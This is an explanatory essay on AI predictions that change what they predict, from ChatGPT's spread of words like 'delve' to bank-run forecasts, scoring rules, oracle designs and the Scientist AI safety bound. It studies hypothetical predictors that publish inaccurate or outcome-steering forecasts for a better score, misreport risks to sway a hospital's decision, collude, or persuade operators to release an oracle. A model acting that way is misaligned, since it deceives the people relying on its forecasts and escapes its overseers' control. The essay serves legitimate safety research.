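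A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), gives weaker support. It compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. Two of the other six became significantly less common. Among 87 synonyms, about as many rose as fell. The paper leaves the cause open, because comparing the two periods cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes in those years.

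Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would use. The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The test came soon after the game, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

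The chatbot in the experiment had instructions about its own words and no score that depended on the players' words. As for ChatGPT, Anderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that models came to overuse these words when developers trained them on human preferences between answers, so using "delve" may have raised the model's score. But those ratings came before ChatGPT could have changed how podcast guests spoke, and nobody scored the model on the guests' vocabulary. The model's choice of words affected both its score and, much later, people's speech, but that speech did not affect the score. ChatGPT is therefore a real example of Case B, with hundreds of millions of users.

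All those users heard the same preferences, so the effect was far from random. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to a hub with many spokes. In their simulation of a social network, one stubborn speaker at a hub spread a word much further than an equally stubborn speaker placed at random, and the word reached people who had never had contact with the hub.

The later fall in the use of "delve" shows that people can correct this kind of effect. The word became known as a sign of AI writing, speakers seem to have started avoiding it, and OpenAI's newer models use it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected. Few people joke about those words, and speakers who haven't noticed a habit have difficulty avoiding it.

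The changed language can also return to the models, because developers train new models on text and transcripts from people who have picked up the habits of older ones. Yakura and colleagues warn that human language is therefore no longer an independent source for correcting a model's drift.

### Search results and clicks

Changing what people click on is much easier than changing how they speak. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the order of search results affects clicks. A browser extension rearranged Google and Bing results before users saw them. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google, by 85 people.

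For each search, the extension randomly either left the page unchanged or altered it in one of several ways. When it swapped the top two Google results, the share of clicks going to the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages that would normally include a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with the ads and boxes above it reduced the result's clicks by 66%.

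The quantity they wanted to estimate is called *performative power*, which *Performative Power* (2022) introduced as a measure of how much a platform can influence its users. If z_0 is what a user does under the platform's current choice and z_a is what they would do under an alternative a, then

performative power = max over a of the average of E|z_0 − z_a|

where the average is over users. An effect, as defined earlier, compares one policy with one baseline. Performative power is the largest such effect the platform could have by switching to any of the alternatives on a list. It therefore sets a limit on how much harm the platform could do within that list, whatever its motives.

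*Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the result to a European antitrust case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services. It multiplies the 66% by estimates of how much of the relevant traffic depends on Google, which gives a conservative figure of about 30% for Google's power over that traffic.

The extension had no objective, so it could not have changed clicks in order to achieve something else. The same can't be said of Google's own ranking software, because Google earns money from some clicks and may use clicks to judge its results. The experiment therefore measures how much a change in ranking can affect clicks, not what a search engine without an incentive would do. The researchers recruited people they trusted, who may not be typical users, but the European Commission had reported a similar loss of traffic in the UK when a result dropped two places.

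Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Google's original first result got more clicks in that position than other results did, so Google's ranking partly reflected relevance. But if a search engine learned from clicks, some of the clicks that seemed to support its ranking would have been caused by the ranking itself.

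## Predictions that change what they predict

A recommender is scored on what people do, so it can raise its score by changing them. A system that only makes predictions can score well without changing anyone, by describing the world as it is, but its published predictions can still affect what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on the problem, argues that predictions have such effects whenever they concern people. Sometimes the effect is intended, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

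### A forecast that decides whether a bank fails

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is 0.5 or higher, so many depositors withdraw their money that the bank fails with probability 0.95.

The system's developers score it by squared error. They count the outcome as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and square the difference between the outcome and the published probability. If p is the published probability and q is the actual probability of failure once p is public, the expected squared error is

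(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1. A forecaster with no influence over the bank can reduce only the first term, by reporting p = q.

In this example, predictions of 0.05 and 0.95 are both accurate once published. Both have an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, although the choice largely decides whether the bank survives. The tie disappears if depositors react differently.

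| | Chance of failure after a forecast below 0.5 | Chance of failure after a forecast of 0.5 or more | Expected error of the accurate low forecast | Expected error of the accurate high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Milder panic | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Weaker bank | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.0475 |

A predictor that uses its influence to optimise its score has a reason to publish 0.05 in the milder panic, which helps save the bank. If the bank is weaker, the predictor has an equally good reason to publish 0.95 and bring it down. The score depends on which outcome is easier to predict, not on what happens to the depositors.

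Even in the original example, a predictor scored on what actually happens has a control incentive on the bank's failure. If it published 0.05 and the bank were still as likely to fail as after a forecast of 0.95, its expected error would be 0.8575. The predictor needs its forecast to affect the bank in order to be accurate, although the score doesn't favour failure or survival.

### Consistent with its effects or chosen for them

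A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2020 in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that a prediction's influence can also make it wrong.

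Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties of a predictive model. A *performatively stable* model fits the data its use produces at least as well as any other model would. A *performatively optimal* model scores at least as well as any other model would when each is scored on the data its own use produces. With the milder panic, 0.05 and 0.6 are both stable because each matches the probability of failure that follows it, but only 0.05 is optimal.

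A stable forecast is consistent with its own effects, meaning that no other number would better match the probability of failure that results from making it. This check holds the probability fixed while comparing numbers. A search for the optimal forecast lets the probability change with each number, so a system doing that search chooses a forecast partly because of its effects.

Perdomo and colleagues show that developers can reach a stable model by repeatedly retraining on the results of the previous one, if the model's influence is weak enough and their error measure is suitable. Retraining also reaches a stable forecast in the original bank example. If the first forecast is 0.3, the probability of failure becomes 0.05, so the next forecast is 0.05 and stays there. If the first forecast is 0.7, the process settles at 0.95 instead. The developers only match each new forecast to the last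 observed probability, so the predictor has no incentive to steer the bank either way, but its first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

### Why optimal forecasts can be inaccurate

Squared error is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is accurate once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a predictor can influence the outcome, optimising a strictly proper scoring rule usually won't lead it to publish a self-consistent forecast.

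Suppose the depositors react gradually, so that the probability of failure is 0.225 + 0.25p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.3, with an expected error of 0.21. If the predictor publishes 0.2, the probability of failure falls to 0.275 and the expected error to 0.205. This is the best-scoring forecast, but it understates the risk by 7.5 percentage points. The lower forecast calms some depositors, which makes the bank's survival slightly easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss of accuracy.

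The same trade-off arises in most cases where a forecast influences the outcome. Moving a forecast away from a self-consistent value by a small amount s adds an inaccuracy proportional to s² but changes the outcome's predictability by an amount proportional to s. For small enough s, the second effect is larger. The original bank example is an exception, because a small change affects depositors only if it moves the forecast across 0.5.

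Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one self-consistent forecast, yet another forecast scores better. They also show that if the reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, about the distance created by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. These were toy models with linear reactions, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the error in a real forecast.

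For questions with two possible answers, a designer who knows a limit on the predictor's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes this inaccuracy as small as desired. Such rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 and a few cents for precision near 1/2. They also still favour some self-consistent forecasts over others. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple rule for yes-or-no questions that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a model that also includes audits.

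Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the difference between the forecast p and the probability q that it produces. For squared error, this means estimating (p − q)² and leaving out q(1 − q). If two independent cases receive the same forecast and have outcomes y₁ and y₂, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. A lender with thousands of similar borrowers could use this score, but a forecast about a single bank has only one outcome, which isn't enough to calculate it. When the score can be calculated, it rates all self-consistent forecasts equally. This gives a predictor no reason to choose among them by their effects, but whichever forecast the predictor publishes will still have effects.

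### Forecasts for each possible decision

Some questions have no answer that remains correct once it is given. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is too high because it leads to extra care, while a forecast of 20% is too low because it doesn't.

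The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and dies with probability 0.9, so the expected squared error is 0.13. Any forecast above 70% would bring extra care and reduce the risk of death to 20%, but the expected squared error would be at least 0.41. A predictor that optimised its score would therefore choose the forecast that leads to the most deaths.

Boeken and colleagues point out that a correct answer exists if the hospital asks for a separate forecast for each decision. The predictor can then report 90% without extra care and 20% with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, because once the decision is fixed, the forecast can't change the outcome.

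The predictor can still influence the hospital's decision. If it reports both numbers honestly, the patient gets care and the expected error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that the risk with care is 95%, the patient gets no care, the hospital never tests the false claim, and the expected error on the true prediction of the risk without care is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Hudson cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

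Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors and scores each one relative to the others. With two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. If both are honest, they both score 0 whether or not the patient gets care, so neither gains from a more predictable outcome. Suppose instead that both claim the risk with care is 95%, and the hospital follows the more favourable forecast for each option. Agreeing on this lie is not an equilibrium, because either predictor could switch to the honest 20%, which would get the patient care and beat its rival by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625.

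Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. Forecasts about the other options may still be somewhat wrong, because the hospital never tests them. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that make predictors compete in this way can achieve this result. Hudson concludes that honest forecasts of this kind are unlikely to arise by accident.

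In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that accounted for their influence on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

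The theory assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the options are described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to choose without saying what they would order, so a predictor could still influence the order. The method also needs a decision maker who follows a suitable rule, and depositors reading a newspaper don't follow one. It removes only the incentive to influence the decision. The forecasts still determine whether the patient gets care, which is why the hospital asked for them.

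### Two designs for an oracle

In the AI safety literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider the worst case, an oracle that could talk its users into releasing it and would get the highest possible reward if they did. The paper proposes two designs meant to be safe even in that case.

The *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer. The operators occasionally, at random, hide an answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The answer can't affect the outcome in the cases where the oracle can earn a reward, so the oracle has no incentive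 to control the outcome.

Suppose rumours are circulating about the bank in the original example, and it would fail with probability 0.55 if the newspaper published no forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.55, the newspaper prints it, and the probability of failure rises to 0.95. The oracle gains nothing from the panic it causes. If the probability without a forecast had been 0.45, publishing that figure would have reduced the risk to 0.05.

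Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the loss of accuracy in a simulation of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A small neural network trained only on predictions that nobody saw learned to predict profits in those cases almost perfectly. But when it correctly predicted that a company would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8.

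The incentive can also return if users can get similar information elsewhere when an oracle's answer is hidden. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Hiding one forecast doesn't hide the other, so each oracle predicts how people will respond to its rival's answer. The two oracles can then settle only on self-consistent forecasts, as if neither had been hidden.

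The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose answers from a short list that its designers consider safe. People read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next, so the oracle can still gain by influencing the outcome. The list is meant to limit how it can do so. For example, an oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't write a long message persuading its operators to release it. The reward must also cover only one answer at a time. Otherwise, the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

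But if the newspaper asks whether the bank will fail and prints "yes", depositors may react just as they would to a forecast of 0.95, and that one word may be enough to ruin the bank. A short list of possible answers reduces the number of different effects an answer can have, but not the size of each effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They also warn against splitting a long answer between oracles. Even if any 5-bit message is safe, two oracles with 5 bits each can choose among 1,024 combined messages, some of which may be dangerous. The oracles could cooperate to produce a dangerous message if the designers can't check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

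Combining the two designs doesn't solve the bank's problem. An oracle rewarded only for hidden yes-or-no answers would output "yes" if the risk without a forecast were 0.55, and the newspaper would still start a panic by printing that answer.

### Predictors that ignore their influence

One could also try to build a predictor that ignores its own influence when choosing an answer, which Hudson and Treutlein call *consequence-blindness*. Training on historical data does not guarantee this. The predictor's answers never affected the outcomes in that data, so a predictor that reports its honest estimates would behave identically there to one that maximises its expected score.

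A predictor that maximises its score and one that only reports its estimates could behave differently after release. Suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% are both self-consistent. The first predictor would choose 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict, while the second would have no reason to favour either. Hudson and Treutlein think training may favour the second because it has less to compute, but they know of no way to ensure this.

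*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a predictor with no concept of itself in its model of the world. The predictor might learn from the news that a certain computer in Mexico makes influential predictions, without recognising that it is running on that computer. One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe but said nobody knows how to build it.

### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

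Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI's predictor to understand its influence without having any incentive to use it. They treat publishing a forecast as an intervention, so the predictor has to answer questions such as "What is the probability that the bank fails if the newspaper publishes 0.05?" They suggest teaching it to do this by training it on small, deliberately created cases in which predictions affect outcomes. Each version is trained on fixed data, and nothing that happens after its release may affect its training.

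The predictor therefore doesn't have to choose between 0.05 and 0.95. It can report that each would be accurate if published, and separate software around it, called the scaffold, decides which to release. The scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(bank fails | do(published forecast = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If several numbers satisfy this condition, the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. If that harm is the bank's failure, the scaffold publishes 0.05.

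This moves the incentive into the scaffold's rule, where people can inspect it. The predictor isn't supposed to have any incentive to affect the bank's survival, but the rule is designed to select a forecast for its effect on the bank. Someone has to decide which effects count as harm. That would be harder for a forecast of house prices, because buyers and sellers want opposite things.

The scaffold may also publish nothing. If the bank would fail with probability 0.02 without a forecast, publishing 0.05 multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.6, even though the forecast is accurate. The guardrail compares the risk with and without publication and withholds the forecast if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that exceptions need separate analysis. For example, a newspaper that normally prints a forecast might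 alarm depositors by leaving it out.

Choosing one forecast at a time may not be enough. In another of their examples, a value moves one step left or right at a time, and it moves right with whatever probability the system publishes, provided that is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent. If the system publishes 0.75 a hundred times, the value moves 50 steps to the right on average, while a hundred forecasts of 0.5 produce no average movement. All these forecasts are accurate, so checking them individually would not reveal the steering. To prevent it, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on consequence invariance, their condition that training must not reward a predictor for what its predictions cause.

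If no forecast is self-consistent, they allow the scaffold to choose one that comes as close as possible. In Hudson's hospital, that forecast would be 70%, 20 percentage points below the resulting risk of 90%. Any forecast above 70% would be more than 50 points too high, because the patient would get extra care. Minimising the mismatch therefore gives the same answer as maximising the score, and the patient does not get extra care. A rule that put survival first would require the scaffold to publish a number above 70% that was known to be false. The hospital can avoid this choice by asking for the risk both with and without extra care, since the accurate answers, 20% and 90%, favour giving it.

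## Whether effects nobody aimed at are less dangerous

A forecast can ruin a bank even if the predictor that made it gains nothing from the failure. Removing the incentive is still valuable if the worst outcomes are hard to cause by accident. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. Against a competent opponent, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. A random player would win with probability 0.01^100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

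Bengio thinks an AI system that set out to defeat humanity would have to make many right choices in a row, because people would resist. According to this small-target argument, so few sequences of choices would succeed that outputs nobody aimed at catastrophe will almost never cause it.

### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a formal argument about the Scientist AI's predictor. They train it towards a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities one gets by starting with a broad range of causal explanations and giving more weight to those that better explain a fixed set of data. Most of the data are records that someone made a claim, with its source and date. A flat-Earth web page is therefore evidence about its author, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. They want the predictor to explain human writing without taking on the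 goals of the people who wrote it.

The main condition on training is consequence invariance, which applies to the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions. It rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that even rewarding future accuracy is dangerous, because a predictor could earn the reward by making the world easier to predict, for example by getting people to kill each other.

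Under this condition, no directed path runs from the predictor's released answers to its score, so the training objective creates no incentive to control anything those answers affect. The effects may still enter the data for a later predictor, as they did with the repeatedly retrained bank forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the condition. It uses *shuffles*, which rearrange possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails for a future coin toss is a simple example. If Q is a predictor and σQ is the same predictor with its questions about the future shuffled, a consequence-invariant objective J must satisfy

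J(Q) = J(σQ)

An objective that rewarded a predictor for causing heads would fail this test, because after the swap it would reward tails. The same symmetry has to hold for every step of training.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a value that moves left or right according to the published probability, with a shuffle that swaps left and right. A predictor that meets the condition can't steer the value to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the value to 0, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles turn the event into a different one, which they do not analyse. For a real catastrophe, it isn't obvious what an equally probable mirror image would be.

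### The guardrail and the dangerous predictor

The guardrail uses the same predictor to compare the risk of a harm H, which the designers describe in ordinary language, with and without an answer. It measures the difference in *log-odds*, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase in risk = logit Q(H | do(release the answer)) − logit Q(H | do(release nothing))

The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. In the bank example, the forecast raised the risk of failure from 0.02 to 0.05, which increased the log-odds by 0.95. A guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold the forecast, and one with α = 1 would release it.

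A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail, for all the questions it receives, raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. This increase is calculated using the posterior, because the predictor's own estimates may be wrong.

The definition describes an effect and doesn't mention goals. The baseline is silence, the distance from it is measured in log-odds, and the threshold is A_safe. Bengio and colleagues are therefore trying to derive a limit on effects from a condition on incentives during training, at least for the single variable H.

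Consequence invariance alone doesn't prevent harmful effects. A predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy it, but publishing 0.5 for the bank in the original example would start a panic. The guardrail wouldn't help, because the predictor would put the risk of failure at 0.5 whether or not the forecast was published, and so would predict no increase.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when the predictor is unsure about a harm, the system will probably reject the request. The rule above doesn't ensure this, because it measures the difference between two estimates, not their reliability. The paper recommends wider margins, or no answer, where the estimates are likely to be poor.

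### The safety bound

Training is partly random, so the same recipe can produce different predictors. Bengio and colleagues want to limit the probability that it produces a dangerous one. They use a loss that measures how far a predictor is from the posterior and is zero only if the two agree on every question. They then sort predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with nearly the same loss. At any step of training,

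probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band among randomly initialised networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Loss band | Share of training runs now in the band | Dangerous per billion before training | Dangerous per billion after training | Increase |
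|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Middle | 30% | 4 | 40 | 10 times |
| Low | 60% | 2 | 200 | 100 times |

The probability of a dangerous predictor, averaged over the bands, is 132.5 in a billion. The bound is R_shell (4 in a billion) times C_bad (100), which is 400 in a billion. It is higher than the true probability because the two factors come from different bands.

The proof is a weighted average like this one, so it holds for any harm. Whether the bound offers any protection depends on the size of its two factors. If C_bad were 250 million in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The case for safety therefore depends on the reasons for expecting both factors to be small.

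### Harms that need many errors

Bengio and colleagues assume that the harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In one example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. They suppose that this would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to illustrate the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

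A run on the bank requires no such sequence, because one wrong forecast can start it. One wrong answer about chest pain can also kill a patient. Low loss does not rule out such an error, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of questions. The paper requires training to give questions about harm a guaranteed minimum weight. But if these questions make up 1% of the weight, and an error on one in 10,000 of them is enough for a disaster, that error would affect only a millionth of the total weight.

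Bengio and colleagues reply by limiting their claim to harms that are not achievable by chance, leaving out honest, uncoordinated mistakes. In the interview, Bengio described the protection as covering anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and added that it is "not 100%". A random network could easily give a bank a bad forecast, so the protection would not cover that.

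How many harms this leaves out depends on why catastrophe is unlikely to happen by chance. In Go, winning by chance is so unlikely because there is an opponent. An AI system trying to escape human control would also face opponents, who could notice an early attempt and stop it. But a harm that builds up slowly and out of sight may meet no resistance. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the same project, point out that rapid disturbances to a complex environment can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor. They cite the influence of recommendation algorithms on public discussion as a cautionary example.

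Like the stability condition for path-specific objectives, the premise requires the world to be hard to damage by accident, and no training method can make that true.

They consider different kinds of accident. A stable variable has to withstand a recommender's hard search for clicks. The Scientist AI's predictor is not meant to search for any outcome in the world, so H only has to withstand its scattered errors, which is easier. Political opinion in the two-post example would not withstand even scattered errors, because a recommender that chose each reader's post by coin toss would still shift the opinions of half the readers.

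### How rare dangerous predictors are

Even if H requires many errors, dangerous predictors might be common among those with a particular loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are rare in every loss band. They represent a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing away from the posterior, with one dimension for each question. The loss band roughly fixes the arrow's length. Whether the predictor is dangerous depends on the arrow's direction, because enough of the error has to fall on the questions that matter for H.

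Suppose there are d dimensions, m of which matter, and every direction is equally likely. On average, a share m/d of the squared length lies in the dimensions that matter. If danger requires a larger share v, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v / r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − r))]), where r = m/d

With invented values of d = 10,000 and m = 100, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of 5%, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰, but if it requires only 1.2%, the formula gives 0.39. A large number of dimensions therefore makes dangerous predictors rare only if the harm requires far more error in the wrong places than a typical predictor has.

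The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely in all directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the loss may barely penalise some kinds of error. Many predictors in a band would then have large errors of those kinds, and if those errors are the ones that matter for H, the rarity implied by the formula can disappear.

A network uses the same weights to answer every question, so one misconception can cause thousands of errors. For example, a network that wrongly learns that people who joke about self-harm are never at risk would misjudge every such conversation. If one network in 10,000 had this misconception, and it was enough to cause the harm, the fraction of dangerous networks would be at least one in 10,000, no matter how many errors the harm involved. Outputs do agree in this way without anyone aiming for it. When three companies' models revised the same student essays, all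 three moved the essays in the same direction.

Bengio and colleagues answer that R_shell is the actual fraction, so it already includes all such correlations. They also argue that a misconception that leads systematically to H would usually conflict with the predictor's other beliefs, and that training penalises such contradictions. A shared cause doesn't have to push errors in a harmful direction. But if errors have shared causes, the relevant number is how many misconceptions lead to harm, which is much harder to estimate than the number of possible questions.

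Another doubt is whether counting arguments are reliable. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises one for the opposite conclusion, that training will probably produce a scheming AI because more possible goals lead to scheming than not. It shows that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which is false.

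The criticism also applies to reassuring counts. Of the 2^1,000 (about 10³⁰¹) ways to answer 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, only one gets every answer right. Trained networks often get nearly all such answers right because the new questions follow patterns in the old ones, even though their training never rewarded those particular answers. So training can reliably reach a result that is extremely rare by count and that it never directly rewards.

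Bengio and colleagues measure the fraction of dangerous patterns among randomly initialised networks, which may already favour simple patterns, rather than among all possible functions. They use C_bad for whatever training adds. This is the right correction, but it means that the huge numbers from the geometry are not enough on their own. Someone also has to show that the way networks learn does not favour the dangerous patterns.

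### What training might add

C_bad would be very large if training rewarded predictors for causing harm, or for any outcome that harm would make more likely. Consequence invariance rules out such rewards, so training could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some other feature that affects selection, such as the size of their gradients or how well they fit the data.

An appendix to the paper combines this with the estimate of rarity. For each band,

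dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − R)

Here R is the rarity from the geometrical argument, and N is the number of different error patterns that would lead to H. K₀ measures how far random initialisation favours these patterns, and K measures how far training does. In the example where danger required a 5% share, R was about 206. With that R and invented values of N = 1,000,000, K₀ = 5 and K = 50, the fraction is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰. With K = 200, the bound is above 1 and gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow with the number of errors the harm requires, and R to grow with the number of possible questions, which is much larger, but they haven't proved this.

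An optimiser that arose inside the network would threaten this premise most directly. The essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter objects that the essay's examples assume an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict. Developers instead build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating from it.

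Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser could arise. Their system has to support its answers with intermediate claims in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each claim. They argue that a hidden optimiser would either show up in these claims or have to produce many coordinated errors, which would raise the loss. They concede that some of the network's beliefs may not be expressible in language and so may stay hidden. But they argue that the pattern needed for H remains rare within each band, whatever produces the errors.

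This reply relies on counting patterns of errors, but an optimiser would be a single cause that coordinates them. If a network contained an optimiser with a harmful goal, 10,000 coordinated errors would no longer be an improbable coincidence. The risk then depends on how many low-loss networks contain such an optimiser, and whether training to predict well makes one more likely. Under consequence invariance, training doesn't reward the harmful goal, but it could still reward a general ability to plan if planning helps the network explain the data.

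The argument also depends on starting with a random network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers would lose the mathematical guarantee if they fine-tuned an existing language model, though he thinks the method might still work. A model trained on ordinary human text may already have absorbed human drives, such as self-preservation, so the fraction of dangerous predictors at the start could be much higher. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, plans to train small models from scratch and to fine-tune larger ones. The larger models would be more useful, but the guarantee would cover only the small ones.

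### When the posterior itself is wrong

The loss and the definition of danger both treat the posterior as correct, but it can be wrong where the data are sparse. Suppose the data contain almost nothing about how depositors react to AI forecasts. The posterior might then estimate that publishing a forecast of 0.5 or more would raise the risk of failure from 0.02 to 0.03, when the risk would really rise to 0.95. The estimated increase in log-odds is 0.42, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would release the forecast. A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have zero loss and, if A_safe were also 0.5, would not count as dangerous.

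Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They expect it to represent uncertainty when the evidence leaves several possibilities open, which should make the guardrail more cautious. This helps with dangers that the data at least suggest. The guardrail also depends on predicting what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe making such predictions accurately as an open problem.

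An accurate posterior could still allow harm to build up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.01, well below α. If the increases add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, turning a risk of one in a million into about one in 46. The paper therefore needs a further assumption, *guardrail adequacy*, which requires that the posterior's own guarded answers, taken together, not raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. Designers could try to meet this requirement by giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among answers, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

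This assumption would be needed even without the argument about rarity. The paper includes a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's guarded answers are safe, the predictor's will be safe in the limit. The main theorem adds protection during training, while the predictor still differs from the posterior. If the posterior were dangerous, more accurate training would bring the predictor closer to a dangerous target.

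### Two factors that nobody has measured

Bengio and colleagues say that researchers cannot directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. To estimate the dangerous fraction of networks in a low-loss band, researchers would need untrained networks that happen to predict well, and these are so rare that drawing at random will never find one. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics that are designed to sample rare states.

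Testing trained predictors directly would avoid that problem, but it would give only a weak upper limit on the probability that a predictor is dangerous. If researchers trained 1,000 predictors and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence that this probability was below about 0.3%. They would also need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor without the exact posterior, which nobody can compute.

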